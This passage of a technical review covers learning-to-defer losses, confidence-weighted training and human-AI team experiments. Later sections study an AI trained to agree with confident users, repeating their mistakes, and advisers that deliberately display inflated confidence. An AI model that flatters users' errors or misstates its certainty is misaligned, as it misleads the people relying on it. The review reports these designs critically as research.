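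The fixed version trains the three models separately and calibrates each one. The joint version has the same structure but replaces every "choose the best" step with a smooth weighting, which produces a fractional q, and trains the models together on the blended loss. It recalibrates them at regular intervals because the calculation is meaningless if their probabilities are wrong.

### Galaxies and breast cancer

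Wilder and colleagues tested both methods on recorded human answers. In the first task, volunteers had sorted images of galaxies into five classes. The person's answer came from one volunteer, and the right answer was the consensus of more than 30. The task had 10,000 training cases and 4,000 test cases.

The second task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. A panel of pathologists had examined 127 images under realistic time pressure, and an expert with unlimited time had supplied the right answers. The researchers pretrained the models on another 270 images that had no panel responses.

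They measured total loss, which is the error rate plus the cost of the questions. For the value-of-information method, joint training reduced it by the following amounts compared with fixed training, over query costs from 0 to 0.2:

| Task and network | Average reduction | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, one layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies, two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
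| Breast cancer, one layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| Breast cancer, two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| Breast cancer, two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.03% | 0% to 2.3% |

The gains shrink as the networks get larger, because there is less need to trade accuracy on some cases for accuracy on others. With the method that learns q directly, joint training also helped smaller networks more on the cancer images, reducing the loss by up to 15% with 20 hidden units but making no difference with 50.

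Joint training also helped more when some errors mattered more than others. When the researchers doubled the penalty for missing a cancer, joint training reduced the larger network's loss by up to 10% with the direct method and 4.8% with the value-of-information method. But with so few cancer images, not all the differences for the value-of-information method were statistically significant.

Joint training changed which cases the model got wrong. On the cancer images, two image features could identify a region that held only 10% of the cases but 68% of the pathologists' mistakes. The fixed model's error rate there was 29%, and the joint model made no errors. But the joint model made more errors than the fixed one in a region where the pathologists were almost always right. The blended loss should produce this trade-off, but 10% of 127 images is about 13, so the improvement in the first region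 is roughly four images. The overall loss fell by 2%. On one class of galaxies, the joint model was less accurate than the fixed one when it worked alone and more accurate when it could ask a person.

### A loss with the right minimum

The blended loss comes with no proof that minimising it gives the best decisions about when to ask a person. Other researchers looked for losses that have such a proof. Their work is part of a line of research called "learning to defer", which *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) started.

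Earlier methods let a model decline a case for a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the loss on that case of the decision-maker who takes it over. In their example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty, it would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer. They proved that the two objectives are equivalent if the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent.

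Their loss weights the model's loss by 1 − q and the decision-maker's by q, as in the version that Wilder and colleagues found unstable. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that minimising a multi-class version of it can also produce the wrong rule for deferring. This version compares the model's log-loss with the person's error rate. Suppose the model can be right about 90% of some group of patients and the person about 80%. The model should decide these cases. But the person's error rate is 0.20, while the model's lowest possible average log-loss is 0.33, so minimising the loss sends these patients to the person.

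The same mismatch had the opposite effect in Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with photographs, where the system never deferred to the person. The network fitted its training images until its log-loss was close to zero, while the person's error rate did not change.

Their own loss treats "ask the person" as one more class. The network produces a score between 0 and 1 for each possible answer and one for asking, and the scores add up to 1. Writing s(y) for the score of the right answer and s(ask) for the score of asking, the loss is

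−log s(y) − [1 if the person is right, otherwise 0] × log s(ask)

The loss is ordinary log-loss, except that when the person is right it also rewards a high score for asking. The system asks the person when s(ask) is at least as high as the score of every answer.

Take a group of cases that look identical to the model. The most likely answer is right with probability 0.7, the only other answer with probability 0.3, and the person is right with probability 0.8. The average loss is

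−0.7 log s(first) − 0.3 log s(second) − 0.8 log s(ask)

A sum of this kind is lowest when the scores are in proportion to the weights. The weights add up to 1.8, so the best scores are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for the first answer, 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 for the second and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for asking. Asking has the highest score, so the system defers. If the person were right only 60% of the time, the first answer would score 0.7/1.6 = 0.44 and asking 0.6/1.6 = 0.38, so the system would answer. Dividing every weight by the same total doesn't change their order, so the system always chooses the option most likely to be right.

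A surrogate loss with this property is called consistent. The precise definition in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) is that whenever a sequence of models brings the surrogate loss towards its lowest possible value, the cost of the decisions also approaches its lowest possible value. The proof for Mozannar and Sontag's loss assumes that the model can represent any function and that training finds the true minimum of the loss averaged over all possible cases.

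Mozannar and Sontag compared their loss with training two separate models, one to give answers and one to predict whether the person is right. The system with separate models asks the person when the second model is more confident than the first. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they simulated a person who knew only some of the classes. Their system was about 1 percentage point more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training images the difference was much larger, 70.1% against 62.3%, perhaps because their method trains only one network. In a test with labels from online workers, who were right 95.2% of the time, the human-AI team was 96.3% accurate with Mozannar and Sontag's loss and 95.1% accurate with separate models.

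### Distorted probabilities

Even at the minimum of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the scores are not the probabilities of being right. In the example above, the model has a 70% chance of being right but a score of 0.39. Dividing s(ask) by 1 − s(ask) recovers the person's accuracy, 0.44/0.56 ≈ 0.8. But a trained network can output s(ask) = 0.6, and the formula then puts the person's chance of being right at 150%.

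*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) found that this happened on 39.4% of test images in a simulation. Decisions about whether to defer can still be correct in such cases, but a hospital couldn't use the figures to judge the risk of handing a case to a person.

Their one-versus-all loss gives each answer its own yes-or-no classifier, and another classifier predicts whether the person will be right. Each has an ordinary log-loss, and the scores no longer have to add up to 1. This loss is also consistent. On the same images, the average gap between the person's predicted and actual accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the earlier loss with estimates above 100% capped at 100%. Team accuracy was similar or slightly better. However, the probabilities of the different answers need not add up to 1, so they don't form a proper forecast.

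### When the model is too simple

Consistency guarantees little when a model can't represent the best decisions, which is also when Wilder and colleagues found joint training most useful. Mozannar and Sontag saw this in experiments with linear models on 200 artificial datasets, where their consistent loss did no better than training two models separately. A modified version of the loss ignores the right answer wherever the person is right, so that the classifier can concentrate on the person's mistakes. It was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training, but the modification makes the loss inconsistent.

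*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) proves that training a classifier together with its rule for asking can be computationally hard even when both are linear, meaning that each divides the cases with a straight boundary. Even if some pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%. Standard methods can efficiently find a linear classifier that makes no errors, if one exists, when there is no option to defer to a person. The proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP differ, as most computer scientists believe.

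The hardness proof turns a known hard problem into a deferral problem. In the known problem, the right answer is "yes" only for cases on the positive side of both of two unknown straight boundaries. Finding two such boundaries from examples is hard, even approximately. If a team includes a person who always answers "no", it can be right every time by asking that person about every case on the negative side of one boundary and using the other boundary to classify the rest. An efficient way to train the team would therefore also solve the known hard problem.

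The result concerns the worst possible data, and real data may be easier. Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method, which counts errors directly instead of using a surrogate. Each training case has two variables, both 0 or 1, for whether the system asks a person (r) and whether the classifier is wrong (t). The classifier's error counts only if the system doesn't ask, so it enters the total as (1 − r)t. Because both variables are 0 or 1, this product equals the larger of 0 and t − r. Replacing the product this way turns the task into a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of problem that commercial software can handle. A developer can add a limit on how often the system asks, or require equal error rates for different groups. With two yes-or-no variables for every training case, the method is practical only for datasets of moderate size.

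For larger problems, they propose another surrogate:

−2 log( s(y) + [1 if the person is right, otherwise 0] × s(ask) )

This loss is 0 when the person is right and the system gives all of its score to asking. Mozannar and Sontag's loss would be infinite there, because the right answer's score, s(y), is 0. The lowest value their loss can take on such a case is 1.39, when the score is split equally between asking and the right answer. Under their loss, a simple model therefore has to keep fitting cases that it will hand over to the person. The new loss doesn't require this, but unlike theirs it isn't convex, so gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

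The new loss is realizable-consistent, which means that if some model of the chosen type makes no errors, minimising the loss finds such a model. On artificial data where a linear classifier and linear rule could together make no errors, the exact method and the new loss came close to zero error, and none of the earlier methods did. In a noisier test with 1,000 training cases, the lowest achievable error was 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best earlier method, a version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, 21.4%.

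Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, and placed it in a wider family of losses with both properties. They then compared the losses on three real datasets, in three runs each. The figures are the percentage of cases the team got right:

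| Loss | Realizable-consistent | Hate speech | Reoffending | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | no | 91.60 | 66.33 | 96.27 |
| One-versus-all | no | 92.18 | 66.33 | 96.25 |
| Mozannar and colleagues | yes | 91.83 | 66.00 | 96.63 |
| One of the new family | yes | 92.20 | 66.17 | 96.80 |

All four losses are consistent, and their results within each dataset differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. Several of these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The extra guarantee assumes that the team can be right every time. It made a large difference on data designed to satisfy that assumption, but none of the real datasets here satisfies it.

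Mao and colleagues also prove bounds that apply before training reaches the minimum. For the logarithmic loss in their family, if the model can represent any function, the team's excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate loss. An excess loss of 0.005 guarantees only that the team is within 10 percentage points of the best possible error rate. Guaranteeing 1 point would require an excess loss of 0.00005. The actual excess error may be much smaller than the bound, but a developer can't tell from a finite set of training cases how far the loss is from its true minimum. Cases with both a right answer and a human judgement are also expensive to collect. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) therefore designed ways to choose which cases a person should label.

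### Underfitting and the newest losses

When there are several people or outside models to ask, Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds a term for each one that is right. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the search for losses with both kinds of consistency to this setting. But *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a loss can have every guarantee and still train badly.

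Suppose eight experts are each right 80% of the time, and the model's best answer is right 70% of the time. The divisor is then 7.4, compared with 1.8 with one expert. The best answer's ideal score falls to 0.095 and each expert's to 0.108, so a small error in training is enough to reverse the decision. Adding experts also distorts how much each case counts. If six of the eight are right about a case, the loss has seven terms for it instead of one, and the case can affect the parameters up to seven times as much. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on the cases where the choice between answering and asking matters least. As a result, the classifier underfits, learning less than it could. Narasimhan and colleagues identified this problem in 2022 with a single expert.

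One later loss rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who are right. This stops easy cases from dominating, but it also pushes down the scores of the other correct experts, so the system may never learn to choose a specialist who is best for a few rare cases.

Montreuil and colleagues completely separate classification from predicting whether each expert will be right. Their loss adds the classifier's ordinary log-loss to a weighted average of yes-or-no log-losses, one for each expert's predictor. The system then compares the classifier's highest probability with the highest estimated probability that an expert will be right. They prove that the loss is consistent, with a bound that doesn't weaken as the number of experts grows, provided the weight per expert stays the same.

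On CIFAR-10, with 32 simulated experts who had similar knowledge, the new system was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a classifier working without them. Systems trained with two earlier loss functions scored 85.9% and 78.3%, both worse than using no experts. On a dataset about forest types, with five other models as the experts, the new system scored 93.4% and its classifier alone scored 94.1%, so deferral seems to have lowered accuracy.

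This design gives up much of the original idea, because the classifier's part of the loss doesn't depend on what any expert gets right, so training doesn't push the classifier to specialise in the experts' mistakes. Apart from any layers the parts share, the method is close to the separate training that Wilder and colleagues and Mozannar and Sontag set out to improve on. This may matter little for a large network with plenty of data, since the gains from joint training were also small in that case. In the hospital example, where the classifier can do well on only one age group, it would again learn to do well on the larger group, and the team would miss the division of labour that gets 95 patients right.

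### People who see only the deferred cases

Few tests use clinicians' own judgements. Wilder and colleagues' study used pathologists' answers, but the pathologists gave them before the system existed. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a 2025 system that stages liver fibrosis and divides the scans between a model and radiologists. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at recognising early fibrosis. The system reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

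Systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they ask a person. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs, the system deferred 36% of patients to a person with the estimate and 69% without it. The F1 score, which reflects both missed diagnoses and false alarms, was the same in both cases.

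All these methods assume that a person will judge deferred cases as well as they judged similar cases in the training data. But the people who made those judgements usually saw every case, including the easy ones. Once the system is in use, they receive cases selected for being hard. In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, deferring becomes a mistake if this change in the mix of cases lowers the person's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. A smaller workload could also make people more accurate. No experiment described here measured either effect.

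There is better evidence that people's accuracy changes during a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore let the score for asking a person depend on the time and on whether that person's recent answers were right. The classifier's own task stays the same.

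They tested this on photographs, using accuracy curves from three online workers whose performance had drifted. Their system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. When they replayed the workers' actual answers, 200 from each, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to be statistically reliable with so few answers. Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern over time. Removing all feedback about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, but feedback mattered more when a person departed from their usual pattern.

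The replay is more realistic than a simulated person because real answers reflect which images the worker found difficult. But the workers gave those answers while labelling a full session of images, so the replay can't show how they would have done if they had labelled only the deferred ones. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of fatigue may depend on how difficult a case is, which their simulations leave out.

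Mou and colleagues' system also gets feedback on a person's accuracy only from the cases it defers to them. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that the radiologist has recovered. They suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that taking cases away from someone the system rates as unreliable reduces human oversight if the model is wrong, and say experts should be able to override the system.

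## Weighting the training data by how sure people are

Learning to defer lets the system choose which cases a person decides. When the system only gives advice, the person chooses whether to take it, and several experiments have found that people take advice more often when they are unsure of their own answer. Mahmood and colleagues use this finding to decide which training examples should count most. Under their threshold rule, a person takes the AI's answer only when their own confidence is low enough, so someone who is sure of a wrong answer still ignores the advice. The rational user of the team-utility loss looked at the AI's confidence instead.

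### From a threshold to a weight

Write C for the person's confidence in their own answer, from 0 to 1. The threshold may differ between people and change over time, so let F(C) be the probability that it lies below C. The person then keeps their own answer h(x) with probability F(C) and takes the AI's answer m(x) with probability 1 − F(C). The expected team loss on the case is

F(C) × l( h(x), y ) + (1 − F(C)) × l( m(x), y )

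The part with h(x) doesn't involve the model, so training can't change it. Adding up the rest over all the examples gives the ordinary training loss, except that each example has a weight:

w = 1 − F(C)

This weight is the chance that the person will use the AI's answer. If everyone has the same known threshold, the weight is 1 for cases where the person's confidence is at or below the threshold and 0 for the others. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, F(C) equals C and the weight becomes 1 − C. For yes-or-no questions, confidence runs only from 0.5 to 1, because anyone less sure than that would switch to the other answer. If thresholds are spread evenly over this range, the weight is 2(1 − C). Doubling every weight doesn't change which model is best, so 1 − C still works.

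Suppose a doctor is 90% confident about each of 60 younger patients and 60% confident about each of 40 elderly ones. Ordinary training gives the younger patients a total weight of 60 and the elderly ones 40. Weighting each patient by 1 − C changes the totals to 6 and 16, so a simple model that can do well on only one group would now do well on the elderly patients.

The weights depend on the person and stay fixed while the model changes, so they don't create the flat regions that stalled gradient descent on the team-utility loss. But the weights make little difference to a model that can fit every case. They are also optimal only for the loss l in the formula. Minimising the team's errors exactly would require l to be the zero-one loss, but Mahmood and colleagues train their image classifier with weighted log-loss.

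### Simulated admissions decisions

Mahmood and colleagues first tried the method on 100,000 artificial college applicants, each with a grade average and a test score. Test scores were more predictive for the three-quarters of applicants who were privileged, and grades were more predictive for the rest. The simulated admissions officers correctly judged 90% of privileged applicants and 60% of the others.

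The researchers tried five distributions of the threshold and trained a model with the matching weights for each. The matching weights always gave the largest gain in team accuracy over ordinary training. Weights for the wrong distribution usually helped too, except when the officers' thresholds tended to be either very low or very high. The simple weight 1 − C was a good default, which is useful because a developer will rarely know F.

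They also compared weights based on the officer's confidence (1 − C) with weights based on the officer's accuracy (1 minus the chance of being right). Weighting by confidence worked better, especially when the officer's confidence was badly calibrated. An officer who is overconfident about a group of applicants needs help with them but won't take it, so making the model more accurate on that group achieves little.

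The gains were largest when the officers and the standard model were good at the same cases. If they already had different strengths, standard training produced nearly the same model as weighted training. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, reach a similar conclusion from a different theory, in which a person combines the AI's evidence with their own instead of choosing between two answers. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

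Suppose the person and the AI are each right 76% of the time on their own. By Kong and colleagues' formula, a person who gives their own judgment and the AI's equal weight is right 79% of the time if half of the evidence overlaps, and 84% if none does. Training an AI to supply evidence the person lacks could therefore add 5 points to the team's accuracy without making the AI more accurate. When overlap is high, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate, because people who don't notice the overlap count the shared evidence twice.

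### The trial with 130 people

For the trial, Mahmood and colleagues built an image set called WoofNette from ImageNet. It has five categories of easily recognised objects, such as golf balls and parachutes, and five dog breeds that most people struggle to tell apart. The set contains 9,446 training images and 4,054 test images.

The weights depend on how confident people would be about each training image. In a pilot study, 206 online workers classified images without help, which gave about nine answers for each of 500 images. The researchers used agreement among the workers as a stand-in for confidence, C. If eight of nine workers chose the same answer, for example, C would be 0.89 and the weight 0.11. The researchers then trained a network to predict C for the remaining images.

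They stopped training both AI models early, when accuracy reached about 65%, close to what people achieved alone in the pilot. A fully trained network would have been extremely accurate and left little room for people to contribute. In the main experiment, each of 130 people classified 18 images with help from either the standard AI or the weighted one:

| Images | People alone | Standard AI alone | Weighted AI alone | Team with standard AI | Team with weighted AI |
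|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dog breeds | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| Higher predicted confidence | 72% | 85% | 64% | 81% | 85% |
| Lower predicted confidence | 47% | 61% | 70% | 57% | 65% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The figures for people alone come from the pilot, which used different images, so they are only a rough guide.

The weighted AI was 6 points less accurate than the standard one, but the team using it was 7 points more accurate, a statistically significant difference. About 5 of the 7 points came from the dogs, where the weighted AI was better and people needed help. On the objects, people seem to have ignored most of its bad advice. The weighted AI was right about only 63% of the objects, yet the team was right about 86%, the same as people working alone in the pilot.

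The other 2 points came from the objects, where team accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. Mahmood and colleagues describe this gain as insignificant in the text, but their table marks it with three asterisks, which would mean that chance would produce such a difference less than once in a thousand times. The asterisks may be a formatting error. If each group gave about 570 answers on the objects, the difference is about 1.85 standard errors, slightly below the usual cut-off of 1.96 and well below the 3.3 or so that three asterisks would require. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that some object images are hard for people and that the weighted AI helped more with those.

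The standard AI alone was right 73% of the time, but people working with it were right only 68% of the time because they overruled it. An organisation that could use the standard AI without people would therefore gain only 2 points, not 7, by switching to people working with the weighted AI, who were right 75% of the time. Even that gain is uncertain, since the 75% has a standard error of about 1.3 points if the groups were of equal size.

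Losing accuracy this way is not unusual. Kong and colleagues analysed data on 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal decision-maker would, and GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the workers who had its help.

Stopping training early makes the trial less useful to developers. For this task, the obvious way to get more accurate answers would have been to finish training the standard AI. The trial is more relevant to tasks where the best available model is still about as accurate as its users. In further simulations with other stopping points, teams with the weighted AI consistently did better than teams with the standard one, though by varying amounts.

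### Do people follow a threshold?

On the dog breeds, both teams were 6 or 7 points less accurate than the AI advising them. People must therefore have rejected some correct advice, even though they tended to be unsure about the breeds. This is consistent with the threshold rule if some people felt confident about some of the dogs, but there are other possible explanations, such as a general reluctance to follow the AI.

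Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded such choices among 23 experienced trivia players, who competed in teams. On some questions, a team agreed on a guess, saw answers from two AI systems, and then settled on an answer. About half the time, the team had no guess or wasn't confident in it. In 96.3% of those cases it adopted an AI answer, which is close to what the threshold rule predicts. Highly confident teams were more likely to overrule both AI systems, but they still kept their own answer only 38.1% of the time. They often revised it using something the AI had provided, which the rule assumes confident people never do.

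Using one weight per image also ignores differences between people. A dog breeder may be sure about images that divide everyone else, and a developer can't tell this from how much nine strangers agree. In *Mix and Match*, Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024) divide users into several types by how they use advice. On real data, this predicted people's decisions better than the methods they compared it with. A developer could use such types to train a different model for each kind of user, but would need to collect more data about each.

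### When disagreement costs trust

The weighted AI often contradicted people on the objects, where people were usually right. Under the threshold rule this does no harm, because people ignore the advice in those cases. But they still see it, and may think less of the AI as a result. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) ran three randomised experiments on how people judge a model without knowing how accurate it is. People relied on a model more if it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. The effect changed once people had information about the model's overall performance.

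Amin and colleagues base their reliance formula on this effect. Reliance on the unsure cases is 1 minus disagreement, the share of sure cases on which the AI contradicts the person. This gives

team error on unsure cases = AI error + (human error − AI error) × disagreement

The full team loss adds the person's errors on the sure cases, which training can't change.

Suppose a person working alone is wrong on half of the unsure cases. One AI has an error rate of 0.30 on these cases and a disagreement of 0.2, so the team's error rate is 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.34. A second AI has a lower error rate, 0.25, but a disagreement of 0.4, so the team's error rate is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.35. The team makes more errors with the more accurate AI because the person ignores its advice more often.

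For the AI with an error rate of 0.30, cutting its errors by 1 percentage point lowers the team's error by 0.8 points, and cutting disagreement by 1 point lowers it by 0.2. Cutting the AI's errors by 5 points while adding 20 points of disagreement raises the team's error by 1 point. The two changes would cancel out at these rates, but trust becomes more valuable as the AI improves. If the AI is less accurate than the person on unsure cases, the bracket in the formula turns negative, and more disagreement lowers the team's error. The person is then better off ignoring the AI, so training could reduce the loss by making the AI less trusted.

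The trial of the weighted AI gives some reason to doubt that trust falls this steeply. The following rough estimate is not from either paper. On the dog breeds, people alone were right 46% of the time, the standard AI 61% and their team 55%. If people chose at random when to follow the AI, they followed it about 60% of the time. The same calculation for the weighted AI gives 72%.

Amin and colleagues' formula predicts a change in the opposite direction. If people's errors on the objects were unrelated to the AI's, they would have disagreed with the standard AI on about 26% of objects and with the weighted AI on about 46%, so reliance should have fallen from 74% to 54%. However, 18 images may be too few for people to lose trust, and a doctor who used such a system every day might react more strongly.

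### The trade-off theorem

A model can't always be right and always agree with people who are sometimes wrong. Suppose people are right on 90% of the yes-or-no cases they feel sure about. A model that made no errors would contradict them on the other 10%, so reliance could not exceed 90%, and a model could reach 100% only by repeating their mistakes.

Amin and colleagues use "alignment" to mean agreeing with people on cases they feel sure about, and "complementarity" to mean being right on the others. They prove a theorem about a single model that has to do both. It considers a small change to the model's parameters in the direction that improves agreement fastest, and bounds how much loss this adds on the unsure cases for each unit of agreement gained. If the two aims keep requiring opposing changes to the parameters, this ratio rises without limit as the model approaches the best possible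 agreement. The bound is also higher when people are less accurate on the cases they feel sure about.

A simplified example shows why each further gain in agreement of the same size raises the unsure-case loss by more. A model has one parameter θ, an agreement loss of θ² and an unsure-case loss of (1 − θ)². At θ = 0.5, a small reduction in the agreement loss raises the unsure-case loss by the same amount. The increase is 9 times the reduction at θ = 0.1 and 99 times at θ = 0.01, because the agreement loss flattens out near its minimum. By then there is almost no agreement left to gain, and the last step, from 0.01 to 0, raises the unsure-case loss only from 0.98 to 1.

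The same thing happens with any two losses that have different minima, so the theorem doesn't show that a good compromise would make the team perform much worse. Its proof covers models of the logistic-regression type. Amin and colleagues conclude that one model is not enough, but a more flexible model might agree with people about golf balls and still be right about terriers, because the images look different.

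### Two models instead of one

To remedy this, they train a separate model for each aim. The aligned model learns to reproduce people's answers, with more weight on examples where people are sure. The complementary model learns the right answers, with each example weighted by 1 − F(C), as in Mahmood and colleagues' method.

The system also needs a rule for choosing which model's advice to show on each case. Ideally, it would show the aligned model's answer whenever the person feels sure, but it usually can't observe how sure the person feels. Amin and colleagues instead show the answer of whichever model is more confident. They prove that this shortcut comes within a small margin of the ideal rule, but the proof assumes away much of the difficulty. It requires the aligned model to be at least as confident as the complementary one on every case where the person feels sure. When the person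 is unsure and the shortcut chooses the aligned model, that model must also be nearly as likely to be right as the complementary one.

Amin and colleagues tested these ideas on WoofNette:

| System | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained on the team loss | 65.0% | 70.9% |
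| Two models, with the person's confidence known | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Two models, with the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The two-model system with the shortcut produced the most accurate team. Team accuracy was 6.0 percentage points higher than with the standard model and 4.2 points higher than with the single model trained on the team loss. Amin and colleagues report these gains as relative increases of 9% and 6%.

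This test used people simulated from the pilot data, who followed advice according to the reliance formula. The single team-trained model was trained on the same formula, and the two-model design follows from it. The test therefore can't show whether real people would respond to agreement in this way. In the simulation, the complementary model improved team accuracy by only 0.8 points over the standard one, while in the trial with 130 people, a model trained with similar weights improved it by 7 points. The models and images were not identical, but this is another sign that the formula may exaggerate how much trust people lose.

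The combined system was also far more accurate than the standard model (82.6% against 69.9%), so it is hard to tell how much of the team's gain came from greater trust and how much from better advice. The researchers again stopped training each model at about 65% accuracy, which may have caused part of the difference in accuracy. Suppose this limit applied to accuracy over all images, and that one model was right about every object and 30% of the dogs, while the other was right about every dog and 30% of the objects. Both would score 65%, but a system that chose the right model for each image would score 100%. A standard model that was also about 83% accurate would have been a fairer comparison.

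The combined system alone was 7.5 points more accurate than its team, so by this test the best policy would be to let it decide. The aligned model's team scored 60.7%, less than the 65.1% the simulated people scored alone. These people trusted the AI because it agreed with them, but it was often wrong where they needed help.

### Agreeing with people's mistakes

An AI trained to agree with confident people will confirm some of their mistakes. If a doctor were sure of a wrong diagnosis, the system would recommend the same one, although a more accurate model might have led the doctor to question it. Amin and colleagues recognise that alignment can reinforce poor decisions. They still argue for it because, in their behaviour model, people who feel sure keep their own answer whatever the AI recommends. Correctly contradicting them would therefore not change their decision, and it would lower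 their trust in the AI on cases where its advice could help.

This case for alignment can fail if confident people sometimes reconsider. Suppose a doctor is sure about 60 of 100 patients and wrong about 6 of them. On the other 40, the doctor is wrong half the time and the AI 30% of the time. If the AI repeats the 6 mistakes instead of correcting them, disagreement on the 60 sure patients falls by 10 percentage points and reliance rises by the same amount. On the 40 unsure patients, the extra reliance adds 40 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.8 correct decisions. But if the doctor would have accepted half of the corrections, repeating the mistakes loses 3 correct decisions. Repeating them helps the team only if the doctor would accept fewer than about 13% of such corrections.

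The trivia tournament suggests that confirmation can do harm. Gor and colleagues found that when a team's own guess was wrong, it missed a correct AI answer only 3.9% of the time overall. The rate rose to 64.5% when one of the two AI systems agreed with the team's wrong guess and the other was right. The researchers did not assign agreement at random, and a question that misled both the players and an AI may have been unusually deceptive. But these teams could see the right answer, whereas the person using Amin and colleagues' system wouldn't see the other answer at all.

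The harm also depends on what kind of mistakes confident people make. Amin and colleagues assume in their proofs that these mistakes are unrelated to the model's, which they consider plausible because people's errors on easy cases tend to be rare and random. If so, the aligned model can't learn to copy them. When one doctor in ten slips on a certain kind of case, the most common answer is still right, and a model trained on the doctors' answers will learn it. But if most doctors share a misconception, the model will learn that too. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the workers in their pilot may have agreed on some wrong answers. Their method would count these as high-confidence cases, so the aligned model would give them extra weight.

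Doctors may also read agreement as a second opinion, when the system is predicting what they already think. Telling people how accurate the AI is might be a safer way to keep their trust, and it wouldn't require a model to repeat anyone's mistakes. This is worth testing, because Lu and Yin found that the effect of agreement changes when people know a model's overall performance.

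## Adjusting the confidence people are shown

A developer can also change the confidence figure shown beside the AI's answers without changing the answers themselves. This doesn't require retraining the model or access to its internals. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people gave more accurate final answers when a roughly calibrated adviser appeared more confident than it should have. They exaggerated the confidence deliberately, whereas the team-utility loss rewarded overconfidence because of a flaw in its formula.

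### Fitting the display to people's behaviour

Vodrahalli and colleagues used four tasks, each with 32 two-option questions. Participants identified the period of a painting, named the city in a photograph, detected sarcasm in an online comment, or judged whether a person in census data had a high income. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice as a second mark, and could then move their own. They got no feedback on individual questions. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without advice.

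| Task | People | Changed their response | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 68 | 52% | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 79 | 56% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 35% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Census | 50 | 48% | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

People left their response unchanged about half the time, so the researchers fitted a two-stage behaviour model of the kind described earlier. The first stage predicts whether a person will move the slider, and the second predicts how far. Each stage is a small neural network whose inputs include the person's first response, the advice, and details such as age, education and opinion of AI.

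The researchers then looked for the best way to transform the displayed confidence. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the AI's confidence in its recommended answer:

displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. With α and β both at 1, a confidence of 50% becomes 73%, 60% becomes 80%, and 80% becomes 92%. Neither parameter can be negative, so the recommended answer never changes.

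To choose α and β, they minimised the average of

(1 − P) × l( h, y ) + P × l( h′, y )

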